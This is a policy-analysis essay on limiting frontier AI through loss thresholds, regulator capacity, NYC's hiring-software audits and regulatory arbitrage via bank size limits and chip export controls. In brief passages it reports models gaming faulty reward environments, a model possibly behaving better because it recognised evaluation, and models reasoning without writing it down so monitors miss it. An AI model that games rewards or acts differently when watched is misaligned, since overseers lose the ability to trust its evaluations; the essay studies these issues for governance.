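Losses can be compared within each company but not between the two. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its own public version of the index since reasoning models appeared, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to roughly a year and a half of progress at almost the same loss. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

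### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can shift the loss through ordinary choices in training and measurement. A company could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, train the model partly on some other objective, or format the test data in an unfamiliar way. Any of these can raise the measured loss without harming the finished model. Customers do not pay for low loss, so a company near the limit could let it rise and lose almost nothing.

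A developer could evade a limit on a model's loss with a simple trick. Suppose the limit forbids a loss below 0.70 and the model's true loss is 0.68. The developer makes the model put 5% of its probability on nonsense tokens, then filters those tokens out whenever anyone uses the model. Every real token now gets 95% of its former probability, so the loss rises by −ln(0.95), or about 0.05, to 0.73. The model now appears to comply, but users get the same text as before. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe an even cruder case, a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any test text containing a Z.

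A competent auditor would catch both tricks. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where it is unclear what counts as cheating, such as when a company changes its training objective for good technical reasons. They still consider a loss limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because the limit at least involves a concrete measurement.

Comparing companies raises a similar difficulty, even when nobody acts in bad faith. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. One divides the passage into 125 tokens, for a loss of 0.80 per token, and the other into 150, for a loss of 0.67. Only the second falls below a limit of 0.70. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so an unadjusted limit would apply to Anthropic first. OpenAI employees answered that the adjustment is easy. It probably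 is, since one could measure loss per character, but somebody still has to choose which adjustment to use.

### Would a limit make training riskier?

Kaplan also argues that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, which are tasks that reward a model for success. A badly designed reward in even one environment can teach a model to pursue high scores in unintended ways. Some recent incidents involved faulty environments.

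The evidence comes from four Claude models that went through later training together. In automated audits of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest pretraining, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was the model most aware of being evaluated and may have behaved better for that reason. Even without that problem, four models from one company with fairly small differences in score would not settle the matter.

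Kaplan acknowledges evidence on the other side. OpenAI has found that as loss falls, models can do more without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects the monitoring models to improve too, and considers heavier reinforcement learning the greater danger. This objection is the least certain of the three, and it applies mainly to a limit on loss alone, whereas Pachocki had proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements".

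Larsen and colleagues add that companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited at the limit. If someone stole those methods, or the limit were lifted, progress could jump. They still support the proposal because it would gain time, and would like it to restrict research on pretraining methods as well.

### Who measures the number, and who can rewrite it

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. An index is harder to manipulate than loss, because a company that wants a low score has to weaken its product or lie. But it is no more independent of the company than loss is. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation that devised the index, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal,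 so outsiders could not recalculate a score. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that the index's scale also depends on modelling assumptions. A company that had promised to stop at 190 could stay below that score by revising the scale. OpenAI's loss figures also depend on the company, which measures them on its own code.

Limits with precise figures can also depend on judgment. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that governments might eventually limit each company to less than a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, or about 11% over a year. No instrument measures this risk, and one assessor might put it at 0.1% and another at 5%. In practice the limit would be a standard, despite its number, and Lifland and colleagues accept that its subjectivity leaves room for incompetence or abuse by government.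 They also propose letting companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule is far cruder, but an inspector with access to the company could check it by finding out when training finished.

Even an honestly measured limit does little to constrain a company that can replace it. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between February and July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The new policy also leaves the company in charge of nearly every step. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a non-binding goal to build an internal method that could defeat the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders in its reward programme. Anthropic set the goal in February, ran the comparison itself, declared success in October and took the goal off the list. It may well have been right, and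 it published what it had done, but nobody else had the power to overrule its judgment.

Outside evaluators could fix the measurement problem. Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit provided that a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and Pachocki's proposal does not name one. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. These evaluators could recalculate a loss, look for nonsense tokens and test models that the public never sees, but they could not stop a company from withdrawing its promise. Preventing that requires putting the limit in a contract or law that the company cannot amend on its own.

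## Compliance capacity and who has to do the judging

A law can stop a company from rewriting its own limits, but somebody still has to judge whether a model has crossed them. That takes compliance capacity, meaning the staff, expertise, information and money needed to apply a legal requirement. Developers, regulators and outside assessors all need some, but how much each needs, and when, depends largely on whether the requirement is a threshold or a standard.

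### One duty written in two ways

A duty to test for dangerous capabilities before release could be written as a threshold, such as "Run the official biology test, and do not release a model that scores above 60 without the listed safeguards." It could also be written as a standard, such as "Test adequately for dangerous capabilities before release."

| | Threshold | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Engineers who can run a published test and keep records | Specialists who can decide which dangers to look for, design the tests and defend them |
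| Regulator | Experts to write the test and replace it when it wears out, then inspectors to check scores | Experts who can read the file on each model and notice what is missing |
| Outside assessor | A laboratory that can repeat the test | People with enough knowledge and access to design tests of their own |

Officials need experts for the threshold too, but mostly while writing or replacing the test. If officials write a bad test, a dangerous model can pass it without anyone cheating.

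Suppose developers make 30 major releases a year, and a proper review of one safety file takes four specialists six weeks. Case-by-case review would then take 720 weeks of work a year, or about 16 full-time reviewers if each works 44 weeks. If checking a score against a threshold takes one inspector a week, the threshold would require less than one full-time inspector, plus perhaps five experts to maintain the test. At 90 releases a year, case-by-case review would require about 49 people and the threshold about seven. These numbers are invented, but the gap would remain even if they changed a lot. An agency with too few reviewers would have to leave some files unread, and for those models the developer would be the only judge of whether its testing was adequate.

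Regulators need information as much as they need staff. A model may score low on a test because it is harmless or because the testers made little effort to draw out what it can do, and the developer knows which. An official protocol can specify how much effort testers must make. Under a standard, the regulator has to find out how much effort they made, and an assessor can't do that from the developer's written account alone.

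### How many people the regulators have

The EU's AI Office has grown quickly from a small base. About half a year before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wrote that the Office had around 85 staff, only about 30 of whom were working on implementing the AI Act. In November 2025 the Office planned to hire another 53, according to MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. By June 2026 it had more than 140, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a Commission reply to Parliament reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most people in the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

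The 36 people whom Stan counted in July probably belong to the same unit. On 31 July, ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Yet in late September the New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40 people, according to Uuk's summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Either the recruits had not arrived or most had gone to other units. The newspaper also found that limited staff and budget had hampered enforcement.

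On paper the Office has the powers of a serious supervisor. It can demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and interview a developer's staff. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Judging the answers takes many more people than sending the requests. Voss has argued that the compliance and safety units alone should have at least 200 staff. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the current 36 staff to 160 by 2030. AI Founders predicts that enforcement will mostly follow complaints until then.

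Britain's AI Security Institute began with more money than the EU's AI Office, £100 million ($135 million) against €46.5 million ($55 million), according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025). Voss put the institute's staff at over 150 in early 2025, all working on advanced AI. Britain therefore had more people able to test a model, but the institute has no equivalent of the AI Act, which gives the EU the legal power to act on test results.

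California needs fewer experts because its officials have less to judge. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports and risk summaries, but neither it nor the Department of Technology nor the Attorney General has to approve a model before release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the expertise, to design their own precautions while government bodies verify their claims. But the paper concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", and it treats identifying the important incident reports as an open problem.

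Qualified assessors are harder to count than officials, partly because there is no widely accepted qualification for the job. Their career moves suggest that they are in short supply. Transformer found at least two people who had left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has gone to OpenAI. These moves are too few to measure the labour market, but they show that regulators, testing institutes and developers hire from the same group of people. If one of them gets a bigger budget, another may therefore end up with fewer experts, at least until universities and companies train more.

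This matters for any law that gives officials wide discretion. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that such discretion is warranted for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, but sets conditions. No other form of regulation should be able to do the job, the aim should be important enough to outweigh the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision should be capable of achieving it. An office that cannot read the files it receives fails the last condition, however good the argument for discretion in general. (Too few examiners also hampered the supervision of some American banks that failed in 2023.)

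### Employers who decided whether the law applied to them

New York City's Local Law 144 gives unusually direct evidence of what happens when firms do the judging and a regulator has little capacity to check them. Since July 2023, the law has covered certain software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must have an independent auditor test it each year for bias by race and sex, and must publish the results and notify candidates.

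The test is simple arithmetic. An auditor divides the rate at which the software selects one group by the highest rate for any group. If it selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum and requires only that employers publish the figure.

Deciding whether the law applies takes more judgment. It covers software that an employer uses to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies to an employer that gives the software's score 34% of the weight and the interview and the CV 33% each. It does not apply to another employer that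 uses the same software but gives the score 32% and the other two criteria 34% each, unless that employer uses the score to overrule them. Outsiders cannot see these weights, and a busy recruiter may not follow them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, but did not submit applications. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

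| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The researchers could not conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that the law did not cover their use of it. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for cases where outsiders see no evidence of compliance but cannot call it a violation. If the law covered 20 of the 391 employers, 18 audits would mean 90% compliance, but if it covered 200, the rate would be 9%. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer published an audit with a disclaimer that the law did not cover its software.

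The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fell below that figure. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Employers had a reason to, since a bad ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected candidate sue them. The penalty for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The study's figures are what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, though it could not prove that they were.

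### What the city's inspectors missed

The New York State Comptroller later audited the regulator, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department did not use its formal workbook for these reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

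The department also relied on complaints to find violations, but when auditors called the city's hotline about hiring software, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. Even a well-run hotline might have received few complaints, because a candidate cannot tell whether the software falls under the law. *Null Compliance*, published a year after the law took effect, identified no complaints.

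Employers could decide whether the law covered them, which hid possible violations, and inspectors missed problems in documents that anyone could read. Better wording would address the employers' discretion but not the inspectors' mistakes. Checking a published audit against a list of legal requirements is about as close to applying a bright-line rule as AI regulation gets, but it still required training and attention that the department did not provide.

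More capacity may change the results. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their software. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the department had more money and staff, had a new Research and Analytics Division, and was paying particular attention to automated decisions. The law firm advised companies to list the hiring software they use before the department contacts them. Repeating the Comptroller's exercise would show whether the extra staff find what their predecessors missed.

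Local Law 144 concerns bias, and much about it does not carry over to catastrophic risk. It applies to many scattered employers, most of whom lease their software and know little about how it works. Frontier developers are few, well known and technically expert. They also have less room to claim that the law doesn't cover them, because a compute threshold does not depend on how a company says it uses its model.

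The problem of null compliance can still arise one step later, when a developer reports finding no dangerous capability. The model may be harmless, or the developer may have set its threshold too high or tested too gently, and outsiders see the same clean report in each case. The employers were reluctant to publish bad ratios, and a developer that expects its test results to appear in a lawsuit has a similar reason to run fewer tests. *Null Compliance* recommends covering any system that turns candidates' data into a score or ranking, whatever the employer says about its use, and collecting all the audits in one place. The equivalent for AI safety would be to require specified tests of every covered model and to have developers send all the results, including the unfavourable ones, to the regulator.

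### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The EU met a shortage of a different kind when it tried to apply broad duties to many ordinary companies. It had been relying on technical standards to explain duties such as "appropriate" robustness for high-risk systems. (A technical standard is a detailed document of requirements and test methods. Despite its name, it often works more like a set of rules than like a legal standard such as reasonable care.)

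Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that without common standards, each provider has to invent its own way to prove that its system is good enough. Each assessor then has to evaluate evidence in an unfamiliar form, with little basis for comparing cases. Every assessment therefore takes up the time of scarce experts, which a common method is meant to save.

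Writing a common method is difficult because independent laboratories must be able to repeat a test and get similar results. An AI model can give different answers to the same question, so the document has to define how much variation is acceptable. Small changes in the test data can also cause large drops in performance. Providers update their models often, and repeating every test after each update could cost too much, so somebody has to decide which changes require retesting. No single error rate suits every use, so Bisconti and Galisai, like Tamponi and colleagues, want general documents on methods and separate documents that set the pass marks for each sector.

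That work was not ready in time, and the EU moved its deadlines:

- For high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and education, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.
- For high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models went ahead. Those companies have their own specialists and had helped to shape a Code of Practice, so they could begin without finished technical standards. The contrast suggests that a few expert firms can work with a vague duty sooner than thousands of others can. The comparison is imperfect because, as Uuk notes, fears about European competitiveness also slowed the Act. But the late standards gave opponents of the original deadline a good practical argument, which was that providers would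 have had to do what was "appropriate" before anyone could tell them what that meant.

### Do standards favour large firms?

People often argue that standards favour large companies, which can pay lawyers and scientists to interpret them, while rules favour small ones. Basic arithmetic supports this. Suppose a developer spends $100,000 to follow a simple rule but $600,000 to interpret a standard and defend its interpretation. For a start-up with $20 million in revenue, the cost rises from 0.5% of revenue to 3%. For a company with $20 billion, it rises from 0.0005% to 0.003%, which is still negligible.

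Rules also let small firms buy ready-made compliance tools. Local Law 144 specifies the required calculations, so a vendor can build them into software once and sell it to many employers. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe such a tool, which their auditing firm built to streamline compliance. A judgment that a start-up's precautions were reasonable is harder to sell this way, because it depends on the start-up's own model and circumstances.

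But the argument depends on the rule being cheap to follow. If the rule required a $4 million laboratory trial before every release, the start-up would have to spend 20% of its revenue. A standard could let it run a cheaper test if its model had little knowledge of biology, and a sensible official might expect less from it than from a company with a stronger model. Small banks also struggle with expensive requirements, because building statistical risk models costs them far more relative to their size. What a duty requires can therefore affect small firms more than whether it is a rule or a standard.

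Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty, but this addresses the worry about small firms only while the law covers a handful of rich companies. If the coverage threshold fell to 10^25 operations, the law could reach a start-up with $20 million in revenue, and a duty written for Anthropic's legal department would suit it poorly. Lawmakers who lower the threshold to cover efficient models should make the duties more specific for the companies they add, or at least offer them a safe harbour, a specified practice that counts as compliance.

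### Could AI do the reviewing?

If AI tools made case-by-case review much less expensive, the argument from scarce staff would be much weaker. In the earlier invented example, a detailed rule recovered the extra cost of writing it after 22.5 decisions. If AI halved the rule's saving on each decision by making standards cheaper to interpret and apply, the rule would need 45. However, the same tools could also help officials write and update the rule, so they would not necessarily favour standards. If they halved the extra cost of writing the rule too, the break-even point would return to 22.5.

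Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's tool automates tests that the law has already fixed, which is the easier case. Even there, they found problems with the reliability of the data and with which groups the tests include. An impact ratio can be misleading even when software calculates it correctly, because the underlying records may be wrong. The audits in *Null Compliance* also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were too small, a problem automation would not fix.

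Reviewing a safety file is harder, though AI could do useful parts of it. A model could compare a 500-page file with earlier ones, rerun the developer's analysis and list dangers nobody had tested for. This would help a small office a great deal. But the developer could also use AI to write longer and more persuasive files, and the best available reviewer might be one of the developer's own models. An official would still have to decide how much risk was acceptable and answer for that decision.

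A regulator could measure how much AI helps officials review safety files before relying on it. Experts would take a set of sound files and remove an important test from half of them. Officials would then review the files with and without AI help. If officials working alone noticed 40% of the gaps and officials with AI noticed 80%, the case for judgment-based duties would be much stronger. The exercise should also count false alarms, because each one would send a scarce specialist to look for a problem that did not exist.

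## Regulatory arbitrage around lines and within standards

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the form, place or reporting of an activity to lower its regulatory burden without lowering its risk. It is usually legal, unlike smuggling or false accounting. A company may use it to leave a regulator little to review, even if the regulator has plenty of expert reviewers.

Many changes that firms make in response to a law lower risk. If a developer leaves virology papers out of its training data to avoid the expensive safeguards that a model trained on them would need, it reduces both its regulatory burden and the danger, as lawmakers intended. If it has one subsidiary start training a model and another finish it, so that neither crosses a compute threshold, it reduces its burden but leaves the danger unchanged. Both developers want to save money, so whether the risk changed is a better way to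 distinguish the two cases than motive.

Arbitrage takes four main forms:

- *Staying just under a line.* A developer stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations because its duties would begin at 10^26.
- *Splitting or relabelling an activity.* A company divides a project between subsidiaries, or calls a new model an update of an old one. (Enron and Lehman Brothers used similar methods to keep debts off their books.)
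- *Moving to another jurisdiction.* A company that cannot legally buy a chip rents one in another country.
- *Making favourable judgments under a vague duty.* A developer that must decide whether a risk is "acceptable" chooses the test most likely to give that result.

### Banks that stop growing at $10 billion

The best measurements of how firms behave near a regulatory line come from American banks. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 subjects banks with more than $10 billion in assets to an additional regulator, annual stress tests (simulations of how they would cope with a recession) and a cap that roughly halves their debit-card fees. It originally also set stricter capital and liquidity requirements for banks above $50 billion.

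*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, examined banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, counting each bank once per quarter. The share of these observations below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five years or so before the Dodd-Frank Act to 77% in the five years after it. Among banks just under the line, the share that spent the next four quarters above it fell from 15% to 7%. The distribution did not shift in this way between $7 billion and $9 billion, or between $11 billion and $13 billion.

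In *Watch what they do, not what they say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021) used this bunching to estimate what the rules cost banks. A bank that would otherwise grow to $11 billion can stop at $10 billion. It then makes fewer loans but can pay depositors less, so it keeps nearly all its profit. In the paper's model, a bank whose preferred size is x times the threshold loses a fraction 1 − (1 + ln x)/x of its profit by stopping there.

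| Preferred size | Profit lost by stopping at $10 billion |
|---|---|
| $10.5 billion | 0.1% |
| $11 billion | 0.4% |
| $12 billion | 1.5% |
| $15 billion | 6.3% |

Alvero and his co-authors estimate that crossing $10 billion cost a bank 0.41% of its annual profit, so only banks with a preferred size of up to about $11 billion had reason to stay below it. Crossing $50 billion cost another 0.11%, enough to hold back banks that would otherwise have reached about $52 billion. They found no bunching at $20 billion or $40 billion, round numbers with no legal significance, and no sign of these costs before the Act. After Congress relaxed the rules in 2018, the estimated cost fell by about half at $10 billion and almost disappeared at $50 billion.

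Shrinking slightly costs a firm so little that even a mild duty can make firms bunch just below a threshold. A developer whose ideal training run is 5% above a compute threshold would probably also lose little by staying under it. But the bunching also let researchers estimate the cost of regulation, which banks had reason to exaggerate. One industry survey put the cost of the Act at 9.9% of profits, about 19 times Alvero and colleagues' estimate for a bank above both lines. Under a pure standard, regulators have no line at which to observe this trade-off, so they have to rely more on what firms tell them about costs.

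Banks mostly delayed crossing the $10 billion line rather than staying under it for good. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, report that of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks grew more slowly as they approached the line, then faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks.

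### Did avoidance make banks riskier?

Banks probably did not take on extra risk while they waited below the size thresholds. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds grew their loans and their risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more, more slowly. A Liberty Street Economics post raises the possibility that the avoidance is useful, since the failure of a very large bank endangers others, although nobody considers a $10 billion bank that dangerous.

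Avoiding the lines caused problems later and for other people. Ballew and her co-authors found that when banks did cross the line, they bought larger and riskier banks than they otherwise would have. Bouwman's study found that banks just below the lines charged customers more for commercial loans. Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, studied a $250 million line that a 1995 reform added to rules meant to encourage lending in poorer areas. Banks near the line slowed their growth and rejected more loan applications from those areas, and other banks did not make up the difference.

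In 2018 Congress raised the $50 billion line to $250 billion, and the banks this freed from stricter oversight appear to have taken more risk. *Regulatory Oversight and Bank Risk* (Chronopoulos, Wilson and Yilmaz, 2022) compared 20 of these banks with 71 smaller ones, using data from 2015 to early 2020. After the change, the freed banks' risk-weighted assets grew about 8 percentage points a year faster relative to those of the smaller banks. Their share prices also became more volatile and more exposed to a market-wide fall. Some of this growth may have come from banks that had been holding back, but the paper also finds a shift towards riskier assets. Twenty banks is a small group, but the result suggests that the stricter oversight had been restraining risk. A firm that avoids such oversight while remaining just as dangerous would therefore do more harm than a bank that delays its growth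 for two years.

### Chips built to fit the export limits

The clearest documented case in AI involves the chip export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022. They restricted exports to China of chips that met both of two tests. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, which matters because developers train large models on thousands of connected chips.

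Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, expected $400 million in quarterly sales from China, according to Fortune (2023). Its A100 chip exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which eeNews Europe describes as apparently compatible with the A100 but limited to 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia similarly modified its newer H100 to make the H800. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) notes that the modified chips kept the peak processing performance of the originals. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Nvidia shipped hundreds of thousands of the modified chips to China.

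This was arbitrage if the slower connection made little difference to what Chinese developers could train, as American officials believed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes their view that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". In October 2023 the officials dropped the connection test and restricted data-centre chips that scored 4,800 or more, regardless of how fast the chips exchanged data.

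They also added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the area of the chip. Without it, a company could have sold four small chips with a score of 2,000 each, which a customer could combine for a total of 8,000. A density limit can cover those chips because each has a high score for its area.

The new rule was due to take effect the following month, but within a week the government told Nvidia that it applied immediately to some of the company's chips, including the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The research firm Rhodium Group read the rule as a warning to chip designers against making products for the Chinese market, because "The rules will catch up." Nvidia still designed new chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2, which SemiAnalysis found sat right at the new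 limits on performance and density. Unlike the A800, these chips could not keep the full processing power of the banned ones, so the second version of the rule forced a more meaningful concession. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well, then agreed that summer to grant them.

By 2026 attention had turned to where chips were located. A Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on sales to data centres run by third parties. The rule restricts such sales in countries under arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Political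 Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026) lists the five as Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. Chinese companies may next rent chips in countries the rule does not cover.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls also rely on officials being able to follow chips after their sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop buyers from pooling weaker chips. The controls give officials no means of doing any of this. Diversion is a crime rather than arbitrage, but a regulator that cannot find the chips will have difficulty telling the two apart.

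### The same openings in AI laws

Laws on AI models have similar loopholes, but the evidence that companies will use them is still mostly prediction. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* reports that some observers expect companies to stay just below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations or to organise their business to keep revenue under $500 million. Most of 2026's Claude models did fall below the compute threshold, but nobody has shown that Anthropic intended this.

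Bunching would also be hard to detect among so few models. The New York Fed's economists had hundreds of observations. If eight of ten models close to 10^26 were below it, the split would look much like the one among banks. But if developers ignored the line and each model was equally likely to fall on either side, eight or more would still be below it about 5% of the time. Outsiders also seldom know the exact figures. A regulator would learn more by asking developers for their original training plans and the reasons for any late reduction.

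A laboratory could get under California's revenue line by letting an independent cloud company sell its model. If customers paid the cloud company $900 million and it passed on $400 million, the laboratory would be under the line even though its model was just as widely used. Splitting the revenue between two subsidiaries with $300 million each would not work, because California adds together the revenue of affiliated companies.

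*Beyond Training* cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on four ways to get a highly capable model while staying below a training threshold: fine-tuning an existing model, reusing parts of one, expanding a smaller one, and using more computation when the model runs. Each is also a normal way to save money, and whether it avoids regulation depends on how the law counts the earlier training.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. This sensibly spares a firm that adapts a model for dentists. But if the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, another company could add 1.9 × 10^25 without reaching the one-third mark of 2 × 10^25. The AI Act would presume systemic risk in a new model trained with that much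 compute. The amount a company can add without taking on these duties grows with the compute used for the original. A company could also make several modifications of 30% each, and officials would have to decide whether to add them up. The Commission has some room to do this because it treats the one-third figure as indicative.

A developer can also keep its strongest model for its own staff and sell a smaller one trained on the stronger model's outputs. California's law covers such internal models, but the AI Act may not. Companies do hold back models, but they have commercial and safety reasons to, and there is no good evidence yet that avoiding regulation is another.

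| Form of arbitrage | Documented | Predicted for AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just under a line | Banks below $10 billion; the A800 and H800 chips | Training runs just below 10^26 |
| Splitting or relabelling | Banks raising capital through subsidiaries | Repeated modifications, each below one-third |
| Moving elsewhere | Chinese companies renting chips abroad | Keeping a model out of the EU market while using it internally |
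| Favourable judgments | Banks under-reporting risk with their own models | Lenient thresholds and tests in safety frameworks |

### Making arbitrage harder

Treating a corporate group as one company prevents the simplest kind of splitting. Ballew and her co-authors note that a holding company cannot escape the $10 billion requirements by dividing itself into banks of $9 billion each. But Chronopoulos and colleagues cite research on banks that were short of capital and used subsidiaries to issue a type of security that would not have counted as top-quality capital if the parent had issued it. Lawmakers therefore have to treat the group as one company for everything a law measures. For AI, that would mean compute as well as revenue, including compute that a contractor uses to prepare training data.

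The way a law combines several triggers matters more than how many it has. The 2022 chip rule restricted only chips that met both of its tests, so Nvidia needed to fail just one and chose the easier one. California's two-part definition of a large developer has the same weakness. If a law covers anyone who meets either test, a company has to avoid both. The 2023 chip rule moved in this direction by restricting chips with either a high enough score or a lower score combined with high density. The drawback is over-inclusion, because a law that covers every company with high revenue or high compute will also cover a supermarket chain unless it requires some connection to AI.

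Anti-avoidance clauses, which are common in tax law, let officials disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to escape a rule. Under such a clause in an AI law, regulators could treat two training runs as one if a developer had no good technical reason for separating them. They would need to use judgment only in suspicious cases near the line, which would take far fewer experts than reviewing every model. But purpose is hard to prove when the same step also saves money. A developer that replaced a large training run with a smaller one and more reinforcement learning could truthfully say that this was cheaper. The clause works best against arrangements with no other plausible explanation, such as moving a half-trained model to a new subsidiary for its last week of training.

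Regulators can also update the line, provided they act quickly. The first revision of the chip limits took a year, long enough for Nvidia to sell hundreds of thousands of chips. It also showed that updating makes rules less predictable, since a company that had followed the published limits lost its product almost overnight. The Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the Act contains no formula for doing so. The paper also cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26. Raising it that far looks like a mistake after Kaplan's disclosure about the Claude models.

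Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to stay below a line by adding duties in small steps. American regulators did this in 2019, when they replaced the single $50 billion category with several, starting at $100 billion, and took account of factors such as short-term funding and international activity. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring* (2026) found that bunching below $50 billion declined and that banks crossed that line about twice as often. New bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion, where crossing the line mostly tightens duties that banks already have. The evidence is limited because few banks are that large, but it is consistent with the model of Alvero and his co-authors, in which a single cost of 0.41% of profits makes some banks shrink by almost 9%. If regulators split that cost into four equal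 steps, no bank would shrink by more than about 4.5% at any one step, although more banks would be close to a line.

### Do standards resist arbitrage?

Supporters of standards rightly argue that a standard has no threshold for companies to stay just under. A ban on selling China any chip that would "materially help" it to train frontier models could have covered the A800 from the start, instead of a year later under a new rule. Likewise, a duty of reasonable care would apply to a developer that uses 9.9 × 10^25 operations as much as to one that uses 10^26.

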